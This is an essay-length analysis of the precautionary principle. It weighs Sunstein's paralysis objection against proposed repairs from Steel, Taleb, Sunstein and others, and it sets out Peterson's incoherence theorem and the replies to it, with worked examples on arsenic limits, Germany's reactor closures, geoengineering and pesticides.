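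Sachs accepts much of this. He concedes that the principle cannot govern every risk and that lawsuits or informed consent often suit risks that affect only a few people. He thinks legislators should look for opportunity costs, countervailing risks and ancillary benefits before they pass a law, which he calls "simply good decision making". He replies to critics who want a detailed numerical comparison that legislators and their staffs can seldom produce one before a vote. That may be true, but it means that legislators use ordinary judgment to decide where the strong default should apply. Sachs has defended strong precaution as a way to design particular laws, whereas Sunstein objects to using it as a general rule for choosing among policies.

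A burden of proof also helps little once the evidence is in. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* discusses whether to permit biomedical technologies that would improve people's abilities. It points out that a rule about who must prove what does not tell us how to respond to a policy we already know has both risks and benefits. A drug regulator with complete data on a drug that cures some patients and kills others still needs a standard for deciding whether to approve it.

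The argument for shifting the burden is much stronger when nobody has the data. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, so manufacturers had little reason to investigate their own products. Sachs reported in 2011 that basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had introduced in the United States. In 35 years the EPA had restricted only five chemicals under that standard. The European Union's REACH law instead requires anyone who makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical there to submit basic toxicity data before selling it, a policy known as "No Data, No Market".

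Sachs calls the American result regulatory paralysis, meaning that an agency could not meet its burden of proof, whereas Sunstein uses "paralysis" to mean that a rule permits no option at all. Still, the comparison shows that critics cannot object to defaults in general, because a chemical is either on sale or not while scientists investigate it, and the law has to settle which. The better default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on who can most cheaply find out the truth. Sachs makes a good case for putting the burden on the manufacturers of untested industrial chemicals, but a demanding standard of proof does much more damage when it is applied to a drug that might help people dying of pancreatic cancer.

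### Ignoring small risks

Defenders of a de minimis threshold deny premise 2 rather than premise 3. Sandin and colleagues illustrated the need for one with an imaginary food coloring that gives each person a 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of cancer over a 70-year life. If everyone on Earth ate it, the chance of even one case would be less than one in a billion, yet a principle that counted every possible harm would ban it. Sandin and colleagues proposed setting a minimum level of evidence, ignoring risks below some probability, or doing both. In the early 1980s, the FDA had already used such a cutoff to avoid enforcing a law banning any food additive that causes cancer, however small the risk.

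A cutoff is also fairly easy to use, because officials need to know only whether a risk is above or below it. The cutoff defeats Manson's argument from bare possibility.

Steel points out that, for a regulator who applies the strong version with a threshold, the incoherence returns whenever the harm from the precaution also passes that threshold.

| Target risk | Countervailing risk | Result under the strong version |
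|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Below the threshold | The regulator must restrict the activity |
| Below the threshold | Above the threshold | The regulator must not restrict it |
| Below the threshold | Below the threshold | The regulator may do either |
| Above the threshold | Above the threshold | Both options are forbidden |

The threshold resolves the first three situations, but moving it does not reliably resolve the fourth, which is the one Sunstein's examples describe. Sandin and colleagues expect supporters of precaution to choose a lower threshold than other people would, but a lower threshold also brings in more countervailing risks. A higher one may exclude the wrong danger. In Germany, a severe reactor accident was unlikely in any given year, while some deaths from the extra coal smoke were close to certain. If a probability threshold excluded only one of these dangers,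 it would exclude the accident, and the strong version would then require the reactors to stay open.

So a threshold works for precautions whose side effects are improbable or poorly supported by evidence. It fails for large restrictions on things many people depend on, where premise 2 is most plausible. Steel concludes that a fixed threshold is not enough and looks to proportionality for the answer.

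## Can proportionality or a limit to catastrophes rescue precaution?

A fixed threshold fails when the target risk and the countervailing risk both exceed it. Some defenders therefore rewrite premise 1, which forbids any option with a plausible risk of serious harm until someone shows it is safe. They either make precautions proportionate to the threat or apply the principle only to catastrophes.

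The simplest appeal to proportionality is that regulators have milder tools than bans. Steel agrees, but he thinks this does not answer Sunstein, because even a mild restriction, such as a compromise limit on arsenic, can carry a plausible risk of serious harm. He keeps proportionality but defines it more precisely, as one part of a larger theory.

### Steel's theory

Steel begins with a constraint on decision rules, which he calls the meta-precautionary principle. It holds that governments should not put off action against serious environmental threats merely because the science is uncertain. It excludes any method of choosing the arsenic limit that would leave an official stuck until scientists settle their disagreements, but it does not tell the official whether to set the limit at 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015),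 Boyer (2019) reports that Steel takes scientific uncertainty to mean the lack of a model whose predictions are well confirmed for the task at hand. Uncertainty in this sense comes in degrees.

The meta-principle sounds much like the weak version, which critics call trivial. *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (Munthe 2015) credits Steel with showing that the meta-principle is not trivial, because it conflicts with some existing proposals for managing risk. One such proposal is to restrict an activity only after someone has shown that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, since the necessary figures may take decades to obtain. But an analyst could avoid that delay by using rough estimates, so the meta-principle excludes one way of doing cost-benefit analysis, not the whole method.

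Steel gets recommendations from a template with three blanks: how much evidence of danger there must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Each way of filling in the blanks is a "version" of the principle. One version bans any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another requires people to replace an activity with a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm. Steel leaves officials to fill in the blanks for each decision, subject to the meta-principle and to proportionality.

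Proportionality has two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first requirement. Premise 1 is then only one version among many, and officials can look for another if theirs recommends against the precaution they want to justify.

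### Testing a carbon tax

Boyer quotes a version of the precautionary principle that Steel favors, under which society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity can lead to a catastrophe.

Burning fossil fuels meets both conditions. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the climate, and Steel counts the possible results as catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. This version therefore requires significant cuts in emissions.

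Under the consistency test, the version of the precautionary principle that rules out unrestricted emissions must not also rule out the remedy. Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by between 1 and 3.5 percent by 2050. If the world economy grows by 2.5 percent a year, even the higher figure would delay reaching a given level of income by only about a year and a half. Steel sees little basis for calling that delay a catastrophe, so the tax passes the test.

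The version of the precautionary principle that rules out emissions also rules out an immediate worldwide ban on fossil fuels, because there is an obvious mechanism by which the ban could lead to mass starvation. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and manufacturers use natural gas to make the fertilizer used to grow much of its food.

The tax passes only because this version of the principle requires a plausible mechanism for catastrophe. If a mere possibility were enough, the tax would fail too, since a critic can always describe some way that higher energy prices could lead to economic collapse and war. An official has to set the standard of evidence high enough to exclude that story but low enough to include the danger from warming.

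Efficiency then helps officials choose among the precautions that pass. If a tax and a set of technology mandates would cut emissions equally, they should pick the cheaper one. A tax of one cent per ton would be cheaper still, but they can't pick it because it would not significantly restrict anything.

### A war that no version supports

Steel gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of a precaution that might fail under every version of the principle. He argues that if no version can consistently recommend a preemptive war, the principle cannot justify one.

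Supporters of the invasion of Iraq feared that the country had chemical, biological or even nuclear weapons and might use them or pass them to terrorists. The evidence was weak, so any version of the precautionary principle that justifies the invasion needs a low evidence condition. But the danger of the invasion also meets a low evidence condition, because wars often kill very large numbers of people. If officials raise the condition, it excludes the threat from the weapons before it excludes the danger of the war.

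A supporter of the war might make the harm condition stricter instead, so that only attacks with weapons of mass destruction count. The CIA told the Senate Intelligence Committee in October 2002 that Saddam Hussein would probably become less restrained about using such weapons if he thought an American attack was inevitable. So the invasion also carried a plausible risk of the harm it was supposed to prevent.

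A government that fails the test can still go to war, but it must justify the war on grounds other than precaution. Under Steel's principle, unlike the strong version, officials can then use another method, such as comparing the likely deaths.

Steel claims that the consistency test eliminates versions of the precautionary principle that ban everything. Munthe replies that the test judges precautions rather than versions of the principle, so a version that bans everything survives it but never justifies any action. He compares such a version to the rule "do not needlessly torture unicorns", which may be valid but never applies. Munthe prefers to require directly that an acceptable version not systematically ban all options. This seems better, because a rule that condemns every real choice is a bad rule rather than one that merely never applies.

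### A guide or only a veto?

Suppose officials can rank the target risk and the countervailing risk by severity and by strength of evidence. The most demanding version of the principle that still covers the target risk requires exactly that risk's level of severity and evidence. The countervailing risk meets both requirements only if it is at least as severe and at least as well supported. If it is less severe or less well supported, this version supports the precaution without also condemning it, so the precaution can pass the consistency test.

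The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone who wants to guard against the countervailing risk by leaving the activity alone.

| Countervailing risk, compared with the target risk | What some version can consistently support | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe and less well supported | Only the restriction | The new arsenic limit |
| Less severe but better supported, or the reverse | The restriction under some versions, leaving the activity alone under others | Closing Germany's reactors |
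| More severe and better supported | Only leaving the activity alone | Invading Iraq |

The middle row contains many of the disputes that made the principle controversial. A severe reactor accident would be much worse than a year of extra coal smoke, but the deaths from smoke are much more certain. Two versions of the principle can pass the consistency test and still disagree about what to do. One that covers only catastrophes, on modest evidence, supports closing the reactors, while one that covers any serious harm but requires strong evidence supports keeping them open.

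Munthe makes this criticism in general terms. He argues that the evidence and harm conditions can be set in "innumerable ways", which can lead to radically different precautions that all count as proportional, so proportionality offers "scant guidance" about which version to choose. The meta-principle helps a little, because it counts against versions that demand so much evidence that nobody can act on an uncertain danger. In the German case it therefore favors closing the reactors, but it gives no reason to think that the averted accidents would outweigh the smoke deaths.

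The arsenic limit shows a related difficulty. By Sunstein's figures, the old limit might cause 112 deaths a year and the cost of the new one might cause about 30. A version of the precautionary principle that counts only harms of more than 50 deaths a year would support the new limit and pass the test. But the only reason to choose 50 is that it lies between 30 and 112. An official who picks the number that way has already compared the two harms, and the principle adds nothing to the comparison.

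So consistency by itself can only rule options out. Steel's theory gives positive guidance once officials have a good independent reason to adopt a particular version of the principle, as they arguably do with catastrophes. Steel also offers a historical reason for precaution in general. As Boyer summarizes it, long and costly delays in responding to environmental dangers have been common, while rushes into harmful and unnecessary regulation have been relatively rare. The evidence for that claim is limited by the lack of a representative sample of regulations. Boyer adds that even if Steel is right about the history, it covers only catastrophic threats to health and the environment from plausible mechanisms, whereas Steel also applies the principle to preemptive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer concludes that people could not use the theory as a decision rule without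 discussion and value judgments.

A version of the principle must also specify which harms count against a precaution. In a 2017 article on the safety of donated blood, Koen Kramer and colleagues proposed consistency as a constraint on precaution and counted opportunity costs, the good that the same money could have done elsewhere, as harms. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) accepts the constraint as reasonable but warns that counting opportunity costs has a "potentially devastating implication". Almost any expensive blood test uses money that could have saved patients elsewhere, so if those lost lives count, the test may fail the same precautionary standard used to justify it. Excluding them would make the constraint easier to satisfy, but Sunstein's objection is partly that defenders of precaution forget such losses.

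Excluding small harms causes a similar problem. Under the version that Steel favors, only a catastrophe counts against a precaution. Germany's reactor closures may have caused 1,100 deaths a year, which is terrible but not a catastrophe that harms many millions. If a reactor accident could be one, the closures meet the consistency requirement. Efficiency might still have favored extra safety equipment, but only if the equipment would have reduced the risk enough. A precaution can therefore be consistent and still cause more deaths than it is likely to prevent.

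### Preparing for the worst case

Gardiner avoids the problem of choosing a version by describing a situation in which precaution is clearly right. His rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin would be absurdly cautious if used everywhere, so Gardiner restricts it. According to Steel, the restricted rule applies only if nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe.

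These conditions rule out paralysis because they guarantee that one option is safe and requires little sacrifice. Sunstein objects that they hold only in easy cases. Everyone already agrees that society should prevent a catastrophe if doing so requires almost no sacrifice, but real environmental disputes usually involve hard trade-offs.

Steel adds that the easy cases do not show what to do in the harder ones, because rival rules agree in the easy cases and disagree elsewhere. One rival is minimax regret, under which people choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall from the best available result. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and a precaution certain to prevent it would cause a loss of 1. Maximin favors the precaution because its worst outcome is a loss of 1 instead of 1,000. Minimax regret also favors it, because the largest regret is 1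 from taking the precaution and 999 from skipping it.

If the precaution costs 600, the two rules disagree. Maximin still favors it, since losing 600 is better than losing 1,000. But someone who takes the precaution when no disaster was coming regrets 600, and someone who skips it before a disaster regrets only 400, so minimax regret favors skipping it. Gardiner's conditions give no reason to prefer one rule to the other here, and the disputes are over costs of this size.

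### Precaution against ruin only

A bolder proposal keeps the full force of strong precaution but applies it to very few risks. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors propose invoking the principle only if the harm could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In those cases, nobody may take the action unless its proponents show with near-certainty that it is safe. For other risks, governments should weigh costs and benefits in the usual way.

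They give two arguments for treating ruin differently. One is that small chances add up. Taking an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable once, but the same reasoning would allow it repeatedly. The chance of ruin after *n* independent exposures is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Ruin is permanent, as when a gambler loses everything or a species goes extinct.

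The calculation shows that a society should not keep taking such risks indefinitely, but not that it should never take one. If people learn enough from each exposure to halve the next risk, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds 2 in 10,000.

Their other argument is that the harm from ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh, so cost-benefit analysis no longer makes sense. The claim that the harm is infinite is doubtful, because the Earth will not remain habitable forever. Losing humanity's whole future would be an enormous loss, which can justify extreme caution, but it would still be finite and could be compared with other losses.

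Taleb and colleagues apply the principle differently to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which activists often oppose together. They think the harm from a small number of reactors would stay local, and scientists have studied it extensively, so governments can weigh the costs and benefits. They would invoke the principle only if nuclear power grew large enough to threaten whole systems. They think it already applies to genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones and farmers plant the same varieties over huge areas. They contrast this with traditional breeding, where harmful variations tend to die out locally before they spread.

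The crop argument has drawn scornful replies from biologists. According to the Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, the fear is that a modified gene will make one crop so desirable that the whole world grows it, and that a new disease will then destroy the crop and leave people to starve. The lab says this story ignores biological realities and accuses the mathematicians of failing to check their formulas against them. Taleb and colleagues anticipated this complaint. They compare it to asking a carpenter about the odds at roulette, and argue that knowledge of biology does not make someone an expert on rare disasters.

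That reply is fair about the mathematics, but it doesn't show that modified crops belong in the domain of ruin. Whether an inserted gene can spread worldwide and cause irreversible damage is a biological question about how plants reproduce and compete. Taleb and colleagues use the potato famine to illustrate the danger of growing a single variety, but the famine involved no genetic engineering, so it supports limits on uniform planting of any crop.

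### Does confining the principle answer the paralysis charge?

Critics say that nothing is totally safe, and that a believer in precaution should not even cross the road. Taleb and colleagues call this the "paralysis fallacy." They reply that people look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to others, who may even learn from it. Such mistakes do limited harm, and societies have progressed by making and correcting them. The principle forbids only innovations whose failure would bring down the entire system.

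Limiting the principle to risks of ruin defeats the objection that precaution forbids ordinary life. It also deals with most of Sunstein's examples, since arsenic limits, ozone standards, asbestos substitutes and small numbers of nuclear reactors carry no such risk. The limit excludes most of Manson's far-fetched catastrophes too. Taleb and colleagues respond to the suggestion that scratching one's nose might end life on Earth through a long chain of effects by pointing out that nature has survived trillions of such small disturbances.

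A principle limited to risks of ruin does not settle the disputes it was written for. Taleb and colleagues allow that precaution matters more widely, and they think there was a good case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive. But where there is no risk of ruin, regulators balance precaution against other considerations.

### Ruin on both sides

Confining the principle to risks of ruin doesn't solve Sunstein's problem if both acting and not acting could cause ruin. Defenders of genetically modified crops, for example, say the world may face famine without them. Taleb and colleagues call this argument a red herring and compare it to urging someone to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, noting that the United States turned more than 40 percent of its corn into fuel ethanol, enough by their figures to feed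 two-thirds of a billion people.

If they are right about hunger, only one of the options risks ruin. But their claim is about food supply, and the principle itself provides no guidance if that claim is false.

They also reply more generally that an intervention to prevent a real threat of ruin may introduce new systemic risks, so governments should usually remove the source of the danger instead of adding something new. Applied to global warming, this favors cutting emissions over spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If cutting emissions is enough, the advice gives officials clear and sensible guidance.

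Removing something can also threaten a whole system, as an immediate ban on fossil fuels would. There may also be no safe option left. Suppose that emissions already in the air had a 10 percent chance of causing ruin, and that spraying aerosols into the stratosphere would cut this to 1 percent but add a 2 percent chance of ruin by some other route. Spraying would then lower the total risk from 10 percent to about 3 percent. On the infinite-cost argument, both options have an infinite expected loss, so neither is better. The rule that requires near-certainty of safety forbids spraying, even though the rule is justified by the claim that society must do everything it can to avoid the catastrophe.

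The obvious fix is to choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, which here means spraying. This seems right, but it gives up the special burden of proof on the new action, and it requires probability estimates that Taleb and colleagues think are often impossible to make for complex systems. If nobody can say which risk is larger, limiting the principle to ruin doesn't settle the choice. Some people think advanced AI poses such a choice, with a risk of ruin on both sides.

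### Sunstein's replacements

Sunstein did not want to leave catastrophes to ordinary regulation either, so he developed two narrower principles in *Laws of Fear* and the article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006).

His principle for irreversible harm relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed option value in a 1974 article on preserving the environment. Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth $60 million but would permanently flood a valley. The valley has an even chance of being worth $100 million, perhaps because of a rare plant, and is otherwise worth nothing. Scientists will know which in a year. Building now has an expected value of $60 million minus $50 million, or $10 million, so a simple calculation favors the dam.

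Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the dam's benefits to $55 million. If the valley turns out to be worthless, the government builds and gains $55 million. If it turns out to be valuable, the government leaves it alone and gains nothing from the dam. The expected value of waiting is half of $55 million, or $27.5 million. Waiting is worth $17.5 million more than building immediately, although building immediately looked profitable.

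Sunstein argued that regulators should be willing to pay to keep options open when a harm is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions early, for example, leaves people free to decide later how much warming they will accept. But he recognized that precautions can be irreversible too. Investors cannot recover money spent on a solar plant that turns out to be unnecessary, so they have a reason to wait. Regulators can still use the principle to reach a decision by comparing the values of the two options, but it does not always favor protecting the environment.

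Sunstein proposed his catastrophe principle partly because people often fail to take very large, improbable losses seriously. Politicians also tend to delay precautions that cost money now but bring benefits long after they leave office. He wanted regulators to correct for both tendencies. He also thought that a catastrophe may be worse than its death toll suggests. A disaster that kills 200 million people could be more than a thousand times as bad as one that kills 200,000, because it might also destroy the institutions that survivors need. That justifies paying a premium above the expected loss, as people do for insurance.

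If regulators can't assign probabilities, Sunstein thought it might make sense to identify each option's worst outcome and eliminate the worst of these. He still required them to consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates new dangers. So his principle applies to both the precaution and the activity it restricts, without forbidding both. But it offers no more help than Gardiner's or Taleb's when the worst cases are about equally bad and nobody knows their probabilities.

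### Does a repaired principle become cost-benefit analysis?

Sunstein predicted that removing the paralysis from the strong version would turn it into an ordinary weighing of benefits and costs. His own principle for irreversible harm supports this prediction, since the dam example is an expected-value calculation that includes the value of learning. A government that did cost-benefit analysis properly would reach the same answer without invoking a precautionary principle.

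The prediction is less accurate for Steel's theory. Suppose a plausible mechanism could lead to 10 million deaths, and a precaution that is sure to prevent them costs $2 trillion, a little under 2 percent of the world's annual output. If analysts value each life at $10 million, the possible loss is $100 trillion, and the precaution is worth its cost only if the chance of disaster is at least 2 percent. An analyst who estimates the chance at 1 percent will reject it. Under Steel's favored version, the precaution goes ahead because the mechanism is plausible and the harm would be catastrophic, while the cost of the precaution would not be.

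The two methods can therefore disagree. If the 1 percent estimate is reliable, a defender of the precaution needs a reason to spend twice the expected loss. That reason might be aversion to large risks, which an analyst can include in the calculation by adding a premium, much as Sunstein proposed. Boyer regrets that Steel does not discuss how precaution relates to risk aversion, since precaution looks like a natural extension of refusing to take risks.

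The case for Steel's method is stronger if the 1 percent is a guess that could as easily have been 0.01 or 10 percent. The cost-benefit calculation would then favor or reject the precaution depending on a number that nobody can defend, even though the plausibility of the mechanism and the size of the two harms might be well established. Sorting harms and evidence into rough categories is a way of weighing them, but not cost-benefit analysis as economists usually practice it. Whether such a method can also satisfy the axioms of rational choice is a separate dispute.

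## Does any precautionary rule break the axioms of rational choice?

Even if a precautionary rule tells officials what to do, critics can still call it incoherent in the second sense, meaning that anyone who follows it will break the axioms of rational choice. The philosopher Martin Peterson made this charge in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), arguing that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes.

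### Peterson's theorem

Peterson considers people who cannot put numbers on the chances they face but can say that one result is more likely than another. He divides outcomes into ordinary ones and "fatal" ones, which are bad enough to call for precaution, and he allows the line between them to be blurred. Defenders of the principle disagree about its wording, so he looked for a minimal condition that all of them should accept. In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007), he restated the argument as a clash between four conditions:

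- Precaution: if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, people should prefer the less dangerous act.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible situation, and better in some, people should prefer it.
- Total Order: people can rank any two acts, and their rankings are transitive, so anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
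- Archimedes: if a worse ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

Peterson illustrates Dominance with a pill that a sick person has already bought and that has no side effects. The patient should take it, because it may help and cannot hurt. To illustrate Archimedes, he supposes that fever becomes more likely and headache, which is milder, becomes less likely. The situation is then slightly worse, but a lower chance of death could make it as attractive as before.

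In the 2006 paper, the precaution condition also requires that the fatal outcomes not be negligibly unlikely and that one act be "sufficiently" more likely than the other to cause them. Peterson proved that even with these qualifications, no set of preferences can satisfy all four conditions. He rejected the precaution condition because he considered the other three fundamental to rational choice.

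### How the conflict arises

Suppose a district must choose one of three pesticides, each of which could lead to a good harvest, a poor harvest or a mass poisoning. A poor harvest counts as zero, a good harvest as a gain of $10 million and a mass poisoning as a loss of $1 billion. Peterson's theorem doesn't depend on these figures, but they make the conflict easier to see. The last column shows the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

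| Pesticide | Good harvest | Poor harvest | Mass poisoning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 39% | 1.0% | −$4 million |
| B | 50% | 49.1% | 0.9% | −$4 million |
| C | 0% | 99.1% | 0.9% | −$9 million |

B has a smaller chance of a good harvest than A and a slightly smaller chance of poisoning. At these values the loss and the gain cancel exactly, as the Archimedes axiom guarantees they can, so A and B are equally good. But precaution, without the two qualifications, requires the district to prefer B because it is less likely to poison people, which contradicts A and B being equally good.

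Precaution also favors C over A, although C has no chance of a good harvest. It would still favor C even if a good harvest were worth a hundred times as much. And if every difference in risk counts, lowering the chance of poisoning from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent would outweigh any benefit from the harvest.

Most defenders add a proviso to avoid this result. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson examined two such provisos, one of which is to ignore small differences in catastrophic risk. Suppose officials ignore differences of less than half a percentage point and choose the pesticide with the better harvest in those cases. Three pesticides have a 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 percent chance of poisoning, and the more dangerous ones give better harvests. Officials will prefer the 1.4 percent pesticide to the 1.0 percent one, and the 1.8 percent pesticide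 to the 1.4 percent one. But they will also prefer the 1.0 percent pesticide to the 1.8 percent one, because that difference is large enough to count. These circular preferences violate transitivity. Stefánsson proved that, given one technical assumption, any rule with this proviso violates transitivity if it allows even modest trade-offs.

The other proviso is a de minimis threshold for catastrophic risks. This keeps preferences transitive but breaks a condition Stefánsson calls Sub-alternative Dominance, which roughly means that people's overall ranking should reflect their rankings of the parts. For example, if the threshold is 1 percent, officials might approve three chemicals one at a time, each with a 0.4 percent chance of disaster, but reject the same three together because their combined chance is about 1.2 percent. Stefánsson thinks defenders might accept this inconsistency. To avoid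 it, though, a government would have to evaluate at once every policy it will ever consider, which is impossible.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Thomas Boyer-Kassem accepted Peterson's logic but disputed his premises in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). One of his objections is that the theorem applies only when people can list the possible outcomes of each act, while many writers think precaution matters most when they can't. For example, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise, as did the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in people.

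Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that the theorem assumes only that outcomes have some ranking by likelihood and desirability, and nothing about what people know. People could typically work out the ranking if they had more information. Boyer-Kassem accepted this for likelihood in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), but thought some outcomes might be impossible to compare in desirability, however much anyone learned about them.

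Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to Archimedes. Dominance and Total Order are standard conditions, but Peterson introduced his version of Archimedes for this theorem. Peterson had also described the idea behind precaution as the view that people should avoid some outcomes even if the potential benefit is "enormous". Anyone who holds that view denies that ordinary benefits can compensate for a greater chance of a fatal outcome, so the theorem shows only that defenders of precaution violate a condition they never accepted. Boyer-Kassem also gave a moral reason for rejecting Archimedes: it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

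Peterson conceded that the intuition behind the Archimedes axiom is "at odds with the precautionary principle". He suggested that someone could prove a similar theorem for values that people cannot compare. Boyer-Kassem doubted this, since the Total Order axiom would need rewriting too, and thought the existing theorem showed only where precaution departs from traditional decision theory.

Boyer-Kassem also argued that Peterson had misstated the principle, because his precaution condition considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. For example, a team might have two plans for repairing a leak at a nuclear plant. Under the first, at most one of five devices could explode and kill the team, and each has a 4 percent chance of doing so, for a total risk of 20 percent. The second plan has a single danger, with a 10 percent chance of killing them. A cautious person would choose the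 second plan, but Peterson's condition favors the first because 4 percent is less than 10 percent. If someone describes the five explosions as one event, the condition favors the second plan instead, because 20 percent is more than 10 percent.

Peterson considered the merged description better. Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson had not explained why, and that the events might really be different, so nobody could say which ones to merge. This objection succeeds against the condition as Peterson worded it, but a better-worded condition might avoid the problem.

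### A theorem with fewer assumptions

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), the philosopher Rush Stewart proved versions of Peterson's theorems that avoid most of these objections. Peterson assumed that people can rank any two acts, but Stewart assumed only that they find at least one option acceptable in any set they face. Two options may both be acceptable because nobody can compare them. Stewart also allowed for events whose likelihoods people cannot compare.

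He illustrates incomparable values with three options and two reasonable rankings of them. One ranks X first, Y second and Z third, and the other reverses the order. On one natural approach, people may choose X or Z, since each is best on one ranking, but not Y, which is best on neither. So people who cannot settle on one ranking can still have good reason to rule out some options.

Stewart's version of the main theorem derives a contradiction from two conditions. His precaution condition applies to pairs of options that could each end in a catastrophe, where neither catastrophe is preferable to the other. Under this condition, an option is unacceptable if its catastrophe is sufficiently more likely than the other's. The second condition, which replaces Archimedes, requires that the riskier option be acceptable in at least one such pair where both options have the same possible outcomes.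 Stewart does not need Dominance or Total Order.

This also answers Steel's objection that any exact figure for how much extra risk would offset a given benefit must be arbitrary, because Stewart's conditions do not require an exact offset. His precaution condition covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome, so it counts the whole chance of that outcome, and the repair-team example does not refute it.

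The proof is almost immediate, since under one condition people may never accept the riskier option and under the other they sometimes may. A defender can still reject the second condition, as Boyer-Kassem rejected Archimedes, but this is much harder to justify. The defender has to hold that no benefit, not even a cure for most cancers, could ever justify a sufficient increase in a real chance of catastrophe. Counting only large increases as sufficient makes this view less extreme, but the rule would then permit a series of smaller increases, as with the pesticides.

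Stewart thinks precaution can still help when people have a range of probability estimates instead of a single one. He discusses a two-step rule from earlier work in decision theory. Officials first keep only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one of the estimates. From these, they choose the one whose lowest expected value across the estimates is highest.

In the earlier example, a $2 trillion precaution guards against a possible $100 trillion loss, whose probability might be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percent. Skipping the precaution is better at the low end and taking it is better at the high end, so both options remain after the first step. On the least favorable estimate, skipping it has an expected loss of $10 trillion, more than the precaution's $2 trillion cost, so officials take it. This seems sensible, though someone still has to decide which probability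 estimates are reasonable.

### Ranking catastrophe above everything else

Other philosophers accept that precaution conflicts with the Archimedean axiom and try to keep the rest of the standard theory. Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches did this in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021). Lexical utilities give an outcome more than one score, in order of importance. In the simplest case, officials compare options by their chance of catastrophe and consider ordinary benefits only to break a tie. A dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. By this rule, B ranks first among the pesticides in the table, C second and A last.

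This method satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, except continuity. If someone prefers a good harvest to a poor one and a poor harvest to a mass poisoning, continuity requires that some gamble between the good harvest and the poisoning be exactly as good as a certain poor harvest. With lexical utilities, no such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of poisoning makes the gamble worse than the poor harvest.

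Lexical utilities also avoid paralysis when both options carry a chance of ruin. In the earlier example of spraying aerosols into the stratosphere, treating ruin as an infinite loss made the two options impossible to compare. If the two kinds of ruin are equally bad, a lexical ranking favors spraying, because it carries a 3 percent chance of ruin instead of 10 percent. Steel and Bartha extended the method in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) to ask how a government should divide its resources among several possible catastrophes, and between catastrophic and ordinary risks.

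The main drawback of the lexical utility model is that ordinary benefits matter only when the chances of catastrophe are equal, which they hardly ever are. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, lists choice cycles and paralysis among the model's possible consequences. If officials count every difference, they must give up any amount of ordinary benefit to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, and they may be unable to choose when they can't tell which option has the smaller chance. If they ignore small differences, they can end up with circular preferences again.

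Bartha and DesRoches think people can have good reason to use lexical utilities without being sure that catastrophes outrank everything else. When people have to act but probabilities and values are too vague for a standard calculation, the method gives a simple rationale for precaution. That is a reasonable defense of it as a practical tool. But officials would have to decide when a reduction in risk is too small to justify the sacrifices it requires, and lexical utilities cannot help them do that.

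### Can a rule guide choice and still break an axiom?

A rule can break an axiom and still guide choices. Lexical utilities, for example, violate continuity but rank the three pesticides clearly. The strong version of the precautionary principle, by contrast, forbids both a pesticide with a 0.9 percent chance of mass poisoning and one with a 1 percent chance, so it gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

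Peterson's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the strong version as Sunstein described it. That version forbids both options, so it does not imply a preference between them. This means it does not imply Peterson's precaution condition, although he thought every plausible version did. The Rio Declaration does not imply the condition either, because it is limited to cost-effective measures. Steel accepts that his own principle, which includes the consistency test, implies the precaution condition, and he rejects the theorem's Archimedes condition instead.

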